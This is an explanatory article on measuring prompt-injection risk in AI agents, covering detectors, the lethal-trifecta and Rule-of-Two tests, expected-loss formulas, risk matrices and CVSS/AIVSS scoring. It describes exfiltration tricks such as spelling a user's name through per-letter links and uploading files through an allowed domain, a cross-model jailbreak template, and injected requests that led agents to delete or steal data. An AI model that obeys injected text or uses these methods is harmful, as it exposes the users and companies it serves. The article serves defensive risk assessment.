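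Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted input influenced the agent in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, 187 of them correct, for an F1 of 0.928. It caught 37 of the 40 cases where the input affected which action the agent chose. Most of its 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. Most of its false alarms involved actions that only shared a topic with the untrusted text, or facts the model could have produced without it.

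FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path exists between a source tool and an action tool, had an F1 of 0.522 on the same scenarios. It raised no alarms on four of the frameworks. Without those four, its recall rises from 54% to 67.5%, but about half of its alarms are still false. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks built by other researchers, the systems scored almost the same. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than influence, so their results don't contradict the one on TaintBench. But NeuroTaint's large advantage has appeared only on TaintBench, which its own designers built.

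NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini, the small model used as the agent in the main test, to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. TaintBench counts a scenario as positive if it was designed for the attacker's text to have influence, even if the agent refuses and nothing happens. Some of the fall therefore reflects a safer agent rather than a worse detector, but the figures don't show how much.

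Logs also record only past runs. NeuroTaint can show that a path exists, but an attacker may later use one that no earlier run has taken.

### Searching the source code

AgentSecGraph looks for possible paths without running the agent. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that all run a system command. The first passes the model's input to the command. The second overwrites that input with a fixed value, which removes the path. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values. A search for dangerous operations would treat all three alike, so AgentSecGraph also records where the input comes from and whether anything appears to restrict it.

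The analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running commands and writing files, in 67 open-source repositories. It found a link from an input to the operation for 41% of them and a possible safeguard for 13%. The other 59% may still be unsafe, because the analyser mostly follows data within a small stretch of code and can miss longer routes. It found links for 84% of the operations that write files but under 2% of those that control a browser. Cui attributes such differences to the analyser and the choice of repositories, not to real differences in danger.

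Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure and 20 had protections or limits on their use. The cases weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show that a path to a dangerous operation is often harmless in practice. In nine test cases, the graph kept 91.1% of the relevant context, but this figure doesn't measure how many paths the software finds or misses. AgentSecGraph recovered no information about privileges, so an assessor has to add the potential impact separately.

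### The lethal trifecta

Most organisations won't run any of these systems on every agent, and two simpler tests need no software. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three. If any one is missing, the agent has no private data to steal, doesn't read the attacker's instructions or can't send the data out.

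The shop's combined agent can read customers' addresses and strangers' emails but can't send anything out, so it passes the trifecta test. A stranger can still email it into deleting every order, because an attacker doesn't have to receive anything to destroy data. In the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues, a support note caused this kind of deletion. Willison designed the trifecta to warn about data theft, and it works for that purpose, but an agent that passes isn't necessarily safe.

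Even for data theft, it is hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. Willison describes several leaks in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Claude's web tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, but it could follow links on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a site could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and tell Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's log then contained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic later stopped the tool from following such links. Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, allowed traffic only to approved domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own. An attacker could supply their own account key and have the agent upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.

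These cases support reading the third condition strictly, so that any request to an outside machine counts as a way for data to leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits such requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

A strict reading also rules out many useful agents. In *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley thinks people underrate this drawback. Willison responds that restricting an agent's ability to send data out usually reduces its usefulness the least. This works for an agent that summarises documents but not for one that answers customers' emails.

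Some at Anthropic think better safeguards have made the test too pessimistic. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode. An Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". As with Anthropic's browser tests, zero successes don't rule out a low success rate, here up to about 4% of scenarios.

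Willison wants more independent evidence and describes an attack he thinks auto mode might not stop. A software package comes with instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The request is normal, but the helper program steals the data. He argues that a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks is still a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is true of a determined attacker who can keep trying, but when the same email is sent to thousands of inboxes, stopping 99% of takeovers would prevent most of the expected loss, and the risk score should be lower as a result.

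### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers destruction as well as theft. Meta named it after a policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
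- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example of such an agent is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the existing inbox and sends replies.

The shop's combined agent also has all three properties, because deleting an order is a change, so it fails the Rule of Two even though it passes the trifecta test. The split design passes both tests because the model that reads emails has A and perhaps B, the model that deletes orders has B and C, and they never share a session.

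Human approval may be a weak safeguard, however. In a study published by Anthropic, 1,053 paid developers working with a coding agent were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but it still lets 11% through, so it isn't a firm boundary either. An operator who relies on approval to satisfy the Rule of Two should ask for it rarely and only for the actions that matter.

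An agent with only two properties can also do harm. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every such combination "Safe". But if an agent reads public comments (A) and posts replies from a company's official account (C), an attacker could make it post a scam link to every follower, even if it has no access to private data. The rule's wording is narrower than the diagram, since the rule is meant only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. An assessor could also count the official account as a sensitive system (B), which would give the agent all three properties and make it fail, so the result depends on how the assessor reads the word "sensitive".

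Assessing only one session at a time also misses paths that cross sessions. An agent might save a stranger's text to memory on Monday and act on it on Thursday, in a session that reads nothing from outside. NeuroTaint therefore keeps its records between sessions. Without such records, the assessor can treat any memory that untrusted text can enter as an untrustworthy input, so Thursday's session has property A.

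Both tests give only a pass or a fail, so they can't rank the agents that fail. Meta's email assistant and an agent that controls a bank's payments would both fail the Rule of Two, and the result wouldn't show which needs attention first. AIRQ avoids this problem by using the trifecta to set a minimum score, which other factors can then raise.

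## Combining the factors when they depend on each other

The simple estimate of yearly loss, $npL$, treats an agent as if it had one source and one possible loss. Most agents have several of each, and the sources that strangers can write to often have no path to the worst actions. An assessor who has mapped the paths can estimate the loss from each source separately and add the results:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \sum_{s} \, n_s \times p_s \times \max_{a \,\in\, A(s)} L_a$$

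Here $n_s$ is the number of hostile items the agent reads from source $s$ in a year, $p_s$ is the takeover rate for those items, $A(s)$ is the set of harmful actions that $s$ has a path to, and $L_a$ is the loss from action $a$. If a hijacker could do several things in one takeover, such as copying the customer records and then deleting them, the assessor lists the combination as an action with its own loss. Many attackers will do less damage than they could, so taking the largest loss gives a result closer to an upper estimate than to an average.

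### Ranking four agents

Suppose a company runs four agents, each with a takeover rate of 0.2% (all figures here are invented). The HR agent has two parts that share no prompt or memory. One answers questions from a public application form, and the other changes salaries using files that only payroll staff can edit.

| Agent and source | Hostile items a year | Largest loss | Expected yearly loss |
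|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot, public questions | 1,000 | $200 | $400 |
| Inbox assistant, incoming email | 100 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Invoice agent, supplier invoices | 5 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| HR agent, public form | 1,000 | $200 | $400 |
| HR agent, payroll files | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $200 |

The inbox assistant has the highest yearly loss at $10,000, followed by the invoice agent at $5,000, the HR agent at $600 and the chatbot at $400. The chatbot is taken over about twice a year, but each takeover costs only $200.

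A scheme that gives each agent one rating for reachability and one for impact would instead rank the HR agent first. The agent's most exposed source receives 1,000 hostile items and its worst action costs $1,000,000, so multiplying the two by the takeover rate gives $2,000,000 a year, more than 3,000 times the path-based figure. The $2,000,000 estimate would be about right if one model read both the form and the payroll files. Separating the parts removes nearly all of that loss, but a score that ignores paths doesn't reflect the reduction.

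The formula can also be used to compare fixes. Halving the inbox assistant's takeover rate lowers its expected loss to $5,000, the same as the invoice agent's. Limiting what a hijacker can do instead, so that no takeover costs more than $2,000, lowers it to $400. A better model would have to cut the takeover rate 25-fold, to 0.008%, to achieve the same result.

The cap also makes it less important to know the takeover rate $p$ accurately. If a skilled attacker succeeds 20% of the time, the loss is $1,000,000 a year without the cap and $40,000 with it. The capped loss is still large, but an error in $p$ changes it by only 1/25 as much.

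### The covariance term

People often make a similar mistake with averages. A company might report the average chance that one of its agents falls to an attack and the average loss when one does, then multiply them. The correct relationship has another term:

$$\mathbb{E}[pL] = \mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[L] + \operatorname{Cov}(p, L)$$

The covariance is positive if agents with a high chance of takeover also tend to have high losses, and negative if they tend to have low ones. It is zero if the two are independent.

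Suppose half of a company's agents each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year, and the other half each have a 9% chance of losing $90,000. The average chance is 5% and the average loss is $50,000, which multiply to $2,500. But the expected loss is $100 for each of the less exposed agents and $8,100 for each of the more exposed ones, so the true mean is $4,100. If the less exposed agents stood to lose $90,000 and the more exposed ones $10,000, every agent would have an expected loss of $900, with the same two averages. The difference between the true mean and $2,500 is the covariance of chance and loss, which is +$1,600 in the first case and −$1,600 in the second.

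The size of the error depends on how widely the factors vary. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them and $c_p$ and $c_L$ are their standard deviations divided by their means, the true mean is the product of the averages multiplied by $1 + \rho\, c_p c_L$. In the example, both ratios are 0.8, so the multiplier is 1.64 when $\rho = 1$ and 0.36 when $\rho = -1$. With ratios of 3 and $\rho = 1$, it would be 10. Losses from real agents may well vary that much, since some agents can only give a wrong answer and others can empty an account.

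An assessor can't assume that the simple product errs on the safe side. A careful company gives its exposed agents few powers, which makes the covariance negative and the product too high. If a company instead connects its most capable agent to everything, the covariance is positive and the product understates the risk.

### Cox on risk matrices

The same dependence explains why Cox found that risk matrices, which are tables of frequency and severity grades, can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives a small example. Its matrix grades each factor high or low, then rates a hazard high if both grades are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

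Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and risk is the product of the two. Suppose also that each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. In this example every medium hazard is less risky than every low one, so a manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one would always give priority to the less risky hazard.

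Wide grades also cause errors. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's comparison of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency grade, so the ten-pound leak ranks higher because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. Reachability grades for agents have the same weakness, since a public inbox gets the top grade whether it receives ten hostile emails a year or ten thousand.

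Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation Cox had warned about. The matrix still ranked the infections in broadly the right order, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They found a reversed ranking only after adding invented hazards that fitted the same trend. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in their data, and that matrices should inform decisions without dictating them.

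This is a fair reply to anyone who would abolish matrices, but the test was an easy one for the matrix to pass. The researchers calculated the "true" risks from severity values they had chosen themselves rather than measured, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. With those values, the TT virus, which is common and mild, is 30 times as great a risk as HIV. If HIV had a severity of 10,000,000 instead, it would be the greater risk, so how accurate the matrix appears depends on the severity chosen for HIV.

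Vatanpour and colleagues mention a remedy from E. S. Levine, which is to use logarithmic scales, where each grade stands for ten times as much as the one below. Adding two such grades is roughly the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. For the four invented agents, rounding hostile items and losses to the nearest power of ten gives 3 + 2 = 5 for the chatbot, 2 + 5 = 7 for the inbox assistant and 1 + 6 = 7 for the invoice agent. Each of the HR agent's paths scores 5. The grades can't separate $10,000 from $5,000, but the two agents that need attention score highest. The assessor has to grade each path separately, because the HR agent's highest grades come from different paths and would add up to 9.

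*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse company data, keeps the factors separate. It reports how often attacks succeed and, for attacks that hijack the agent, grades on a five-level scale how far the effects spread. This preserves more information than a single number, but someone still has to decide whether a common small failure matters more than a rare large one.

### Counting one fact twice

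Factors can also depend on each other because of how a scheme defines them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in banks:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,\mathcal{T}$$

Impact $I$ runs from 1 to 10, autonomy $A$ from 1 to 5, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. Under plain addition without the cap, an agent with many low-weight tools can score too high. In one example, an agent can only read data but has 60 tools, each with a weight of 0.5. Its impact times autonomy is 2 and its uncapped tool total is 30, so adding them gives 32, near the top of the list. With the cap and the formula's weights, it scores 9.2 and belongs in the lowest tier.

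Impact and autonomy overlap. An agent gets an impact of 10 if it can write directly to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", and an autonomy of 5 if nobody reviews its individual actions. Adding a human approval step lowers both ratings, so multiplying them counts the same safeguard twice. Across the 17 invented agents that Narayanan and Nagaraj use as an illustration, impact and autonomy have a correlation of about 0.92. The formula also has no term for who can reach the agent, so opening a private agent to public email wouldn't change its score unless doing so added a tool.

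### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Multiplying real estimates avoids the trouble with grades, but the estimates may still depend on each other. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to prioritize protections against terrorism. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. These correspond closely to $n$, $p$ and $L$.

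*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations between its factors and that nobody can define the inputs without a good deal of subjective judgement. It also argues that the resulting risks don't show a defender how best to spend a budget and can't simply be added together. For example, if two agents can leak the same customer list, a second leak may do little extra harm, so adding their separate losses can overstate the total.

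The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) largely agreed. It accepted the three factors as a way to think about risk, but found their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It was much more positive about risk estimates for floods and earthquakes, which have long records and don't react to what their victims do. Even those estimates are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, which is a reason to doubt the precision of any dollar figure for an AI agent.

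People change their behaviour in response to protection, even when the hazard doesn't adapt to it. The council gives the example of flood defences that encourage building on the flood plain, so that a flood does more damage. A company may likewise give an agent more access once it seems safer. If the inbox assistant's takeover rate halves and its owner responds by giving it access to assets worth three times as much, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $15,000.

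*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the product as a useful first-order indicator. In its version, the second factor is the chance that an attack succeeds if it occurs. Analysts estimate everything from current defences and knowledge, and estimate the probabilities again when defences change. The paper also argues that numbers communicate better than words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

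Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't base an estimate on information that only the attackers have. They also pointed out that one small counterexample disproves the general claim that the formula ranks risks correctly. That is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, and neither side produced much evidence on that.

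Multiplying the factors is sound if each one is conditional on those before it: the number of attacks, the share of those attacks that succeed and the average loss per successful attack. The dispute is about whether anyone can supply these numbers. For agents, as for terrorism, the number of attacks is the hardest to supply.

### Tools that work in both directions

Some dependence comes from the tools themselves. Email connectors and web browsers, for example, both let strangers' text in and data out.

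Suppose a reporting agent reads only an internal database. It encounters 0.1 hostile items a year and could do $1,000 of damage if taken over. At a takeover rate of 0.2%, its expected loss is 20 cents a year. If it could also receive email but not send it, the number of hostile items $n$ would rise to 100 a year and the expected loss to $200. If it could send email but not receive it, the possible damage $L$ would rise to $50,000 and the expected loss to $10. If it could do both, the expected loss would be $10,000. An assessor who calculated the two effects separately and added them would get only about $210.

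This is one reason to expect exposure and impact ratings to be correlated in schemes that score them separately, such as AIRQ. It also means restricting one tool can be an unusually effective way to reduce risk. If the reporting agent only needs to send reports, removing its access to incoming mail cuts the expected loss from $10,000 to $10.

### Attackers who choose their targets

The number of attacks on an agent partly depends on what attackers could gain from it. A criminal has little reason to spend a week attacking an agent that can only reveal opening hours. High-impact agents tend to attract more skilled and persistent attackers, so $n$ and $p$ tend to rise with $L$.

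Attackers may also know more than the defender. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a terrorist choosing between two cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success in city A and 60% in city B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each. An attacker who knows only this will choose B, so the defender should protect B.

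The answer changes if the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, even though the defender's original probabilities stay the same. There is a 60% chance that it would work, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both saves 576,000. An attacker can gain the same advantage by installing a copy of a popular coding agent and rehearsing on it.

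Past success rates can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox give an invented record of two kinds of attack by skilled and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with attack B, but A looks four times as successful overall because skilled attackers mostly chose it. Blocking A would push the skilled attackers towards the attack that works better. The same effect could distort comparisons of takeover rates if the best attackers concentrate on certain models. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition faced 130 to 160 participants each, which makes a large distortion less likely. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate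 influence on the results, so a large distortion is still possible.

Attackers who switch targets can also change which control saves more. The four invented agents have a combined expected loss of $16,000 a year. If attackers don't switch targets, capping the inbox assistant's loss at $2,000 saves $9,600, while halving every agent's takeover rate saves $8,000. But the cap makes the inbox assistant a less attractive target, so some attackers may move to the invoice agent. If the invoice agent's hostile items rise from 5 to 10 a year as a result, the cap saves only $4,600. Halving every takeover rate doesn't change how attractive the agents are relative to each other, so it gives attackers less reason to move.

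Cox's alternative to the product formula handles this by having the defender predict the attacker's best response to each option, then choose the option with the lowest loss after that response. To make the prediction, the defender needs some idea of what attackers want. Levine (2012) describes a way to calculate the chances of different attacks from a model of the attacker's values, allowing for the defender's uncertainty about those values. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what attackers can find out choose the option whose worst result across all plausible probabilities is least bad.

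Few security teams will build such a model for an invoice agent, but they can still estimate $n$ separately for mass attacks and targeted attacks. A criminal who sends the same email to a million inboxes doesn't know which agents are valuable, so for mass attacks $n$ hardly depends on $L$ and the path-based formula works well. For targeted attacks, the team can recalculate the losses after each proposed fix, assuming some attackers move to the next most valuable agent they can reach. For example, a stranger who gives up on the inbox assistant can't write to the invoice agent without first becoming an approved supplier.

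A risk score can influence attackers. Brown and Cox describe one attacker who avoids the attacks a defender ranks as most likely, in case the defender is ready for them, and another who tries whatever the defender thinks will succeed. Whatever evidence went into the ranking, the first attacker makes it wrong and the second makes it come true. This is a good reason not to publish detailed scores for agents in use, though an attacker who can test the agent directly may not need them.

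### Models that balk at drastic requests

Another kind of dependence favours the defender. A model may refuse to delete a production database more often than it refuses to relabel a task, in which case the takeover rate would fall as the harm rises.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, using ten real MCP servers that gave agents 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 injected ones, each with a plausible reason attached, and tested four models on 500 combinations. Each model ran in ReAct mode, where it chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and in Plan-and-Execute mode, where it wrote a full plan first. Attacks succeeded on average 90.55% of the time in ReAct mode and 79.05% in Plan-and-Execute mode. The second rate is probably lower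 because a plan written in advance helps the model notice a request that doesn't belong.

Zhang and colleagues report that requests involving critical privileges were more likely to make the models cautious, especially with a plan. The models often asked for confirmation because they recognised that the damage would be irreversible. Averaging the four models' results for each type of attack shows how much difference this made:

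| Goal of the attack | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a workspace | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| Destroying data | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Stealing data | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Disrupting infrastructure | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Exhausting resources | 83.2% | 74.6% |

Attacks on infrastructure succeeded less often than tampering with a workspace, which includes mild actions such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, by 5 percentage points in one mode and 10 in the other. But destroying data, one of the most drastic goals, was the second most successful in both modes. This much caution does little to reduce risk, because a fall from 83.6% to 74.1% cuts the expected loss by only about a ninth, while the harm from the two kinds of attack could easily differ a thousandfold.

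The overall rates are also poor estimates of $p$ for other agents. In ReAct mode, 90.2% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5, but it carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition, which used different attacks, tools and scoring. The difference in rates between goals is more useful than the overall rates, and it may be larger for newer models.

If an assessor finds a large gap, each action needs its own takeover rate, and the assessor scores each source by the largest $p \times L$ among its actions. Suppose a hostile email could make the inbox assistant forward the whole mailbox, which causes a $50,000 loss and works 0.2% of the time, or send a scam link to a customer, which causes a $2,000 loss and works 1% of the time. Forwarding the mailbox is the larger risk, with an expected loss of $100 per hostile email compared with $20 for the scam link.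 If the forwarding attack worked a tenth as often, its expected loss would fall to $10 per email, and the scam link would become the main risk.

### One attack against many agents

The risks of different agents can also depend on each other, most obviously when the agents run on the same model. An email that takes over one company's assistant may then take over another company's too.

Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with a 2% chance of being taken over in a given year. On average, two will be taken over each year. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 3 in 100,000. If the agents are always taken over together, there is a 2% chance of losing all 100. If each takeover costs $10,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year in both cases. But in the second case the company has a 1-in-50 chance of losing $1,000,000 in one year, which a small company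 might not survive.

Partial dependence can make a large incident even more likely. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that somebody finds an attack that works on about half of the agents, and that otherwise none are compromised. The average is still two compromised agents a year, but the chance that ten or more are compromised is now almost 4%.

Running agents on different models gives limited protection, because attacks that beat a resistant model often work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to more resistant ones, and none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template combined a claim that the agent was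 inside a simulation with a fake control panel. It worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These figures probably overstate how readily a typical attack spreads. Only 44 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on others during the competition. But a company with strong models has to worry about the attacks that can defeat them, and those transferred best. Moving half the agents to a weaker model would also raise the average takeover rate, so it could increase the expected loss without doing much to prevent a shared failure.

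Agents also fail together when one uses another's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj record these dependencies in a graph. When an agent fails a safety test, their system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, the failure of one trading agent blocked six others. The graph does not link agents that share a model, so three other high-risk agents stayed in service, and would have even if they were vulnerable to the same attack.

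Yearly averages hide this kind of risk. Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, warns more generally against treating average frequency as a complete description of how often something will happen. An assessor can also report the loss if one attack works on every agent that the same person can reach. For the four invented agents, a stranger with such an attack could cause $50,400 of damage by taking over the chatbot, the inbox assistant and the public part of the HR agent once each. An approved supplier could cause another $500,000 of damage through the invoice agent, but neither could reach the payroll files.

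## Scores that start from a single flaw: CVSS and AIVSS

Few security teams have estimated how many attacks their agents face, how often attackers take them over, or how large the losses are. But most have a list of known software flaws, each with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has built a score for agents on top of CVSS.

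### What CVSS measures

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst rates a flaw on eleven base metrics. Three of them come closest to reachability:

| Metric | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network; adjacent (such as the same local network); local; physical |
| Privileges required | None; low (an ordinary account); high (such as an administrator's) |
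| User interaction | None; passive (the victim does something ordinary, such as viewing a web page); active (the victim takes a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a warning) |

Two more metrics, attack complexity and attack requirements, cover the defences an attacker must evade and the conditions an attack depends on. The other six measure impact, with the analyst rating the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the flawed system and then for any "subsequent" systems beyond it.

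CVSS scores come from expert opinion. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They used a method for rating chess players to turn the answers into a ranking. Five members of the working group then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the designers spread the groups over the scores available in each band. A CVSS score is therefore a position in a ranking, and a one-point difference has no fixed meaning.

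FIRST warns that the base score measures severity and is not enough to assess risk. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case across all installations. An organisation can adjust the score for its own defences and for whether attackers are using the flaw, but the adjustment may be small. In one of FIRST's examples, putting a flawed database on a network that the internet can't reach lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.9.

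### Where an injected document fits badly

Suppose a stranger emails a company a document with hidden instructions, and an agent reads it. The stranger needs no account, so the "privileges required" metric is clearly "none". The other two reachability metrics are harder to apply.

The attack vector depends on which program receives the document. FIRST rates a flaw as "network" if the flawed program receives the malicious data directly, and as "local" if one program downloads a file and another opens it. A flaw in an agent that fetches its own mail would be rated "network", and a flaw in one that reads a folder of saved attachments would be rated "local". The sender does the same thing in both cases, and the agent may be just as likely to read the document.

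User interaction is even harder to score, because the agent might read the document when a user asks for a summary of it, when a user asks about something else, or on a nightly schedule. Insinuator's *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AI email client that followed instructions in a malicious email the user had never interacted with. FIRST defines passive interaction as limited contact with both the flawed system and the attacker's payload. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee used Copilot but never touched the email, so an analyst could defend either "none" or "passive". If a flaw lets an attacker without an account take full control of one system over the network, choosing "passive" instead of "none" lowers the score from 9.3 (critical) to 8.7 (high).

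Published scores vary widely. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 29 catalogued flaws. Two of them, in the agents Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, let a stranger run commands by planting text in a web page, and both score 8.7. A third, in a coding tool for the Vikunja task manager, scores 2.1, although it lets a project member plant text in a task that can also make an agent run commands. Some of the gap is reasonable, because the attacker needs an account and the analyst judged the attack difficult. But the analyst also rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as low, which is hard to reconcile with an agent running an attacker's commands.

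The previous version of CVSS had the same problem with user interaction. CodeAnt AI's *Indirect Prompt Injection (CWE-94) via Email Channel in Nanobot Personal AI Assistant* (2026) scores a flaw that attackers can exploit by email at 9.8 under version 3.1. Vibe-Trading scores 8.8 under that version, and changing only its user interaction from "required" to "none" would raise the score to 9.8.

CVSS has no metric for the takeover rate. Attack complexity is low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success", which isn't true of most injections against a resistant model. It is high if the attacker must evade a defence, but FIRST doesn't count how many attempts that takes. An injection that works once in a thousand attempts could get the same score as one that works nine times in ten.

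The impact metrics also understate an agent's potential impact. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a flaw reveals an administrator's password but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker could log in with it, only the loss of the password counts. This is sensible for a product, because the analyst can't know every customer's network. For an agent, it leaves out what an attacker could do by using one credential to reach others, which may be most of the damage. The LangAlpha entry reports that attackers can steal stored secrets, yet it records no impact on subsequent systems.

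FIRST allows analysts to score a chain of flaws together when one gives the attacker the access that the next requires. The combined score uses the easier entry conditions of the first flaw and the worse impact of the second. Tracing a path through an agent is similar, but the second step is often a tool working as intended, which has no score to combine.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found that CVSS and three other rating systems gave nearly the same scores to different types of attack on language models. The study covered 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft. Three language models supplied the assessments, so some of the similarity may come from them rather than from the rating systems.

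### The AIVSS formula

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to add what CVSS leaves out about agents. It was still a draft in November 2025, when AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March, and it still appears to be the latest version.

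OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but it is worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The assessor therefore starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
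| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive its tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak guards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
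| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or run code it writes |

The formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

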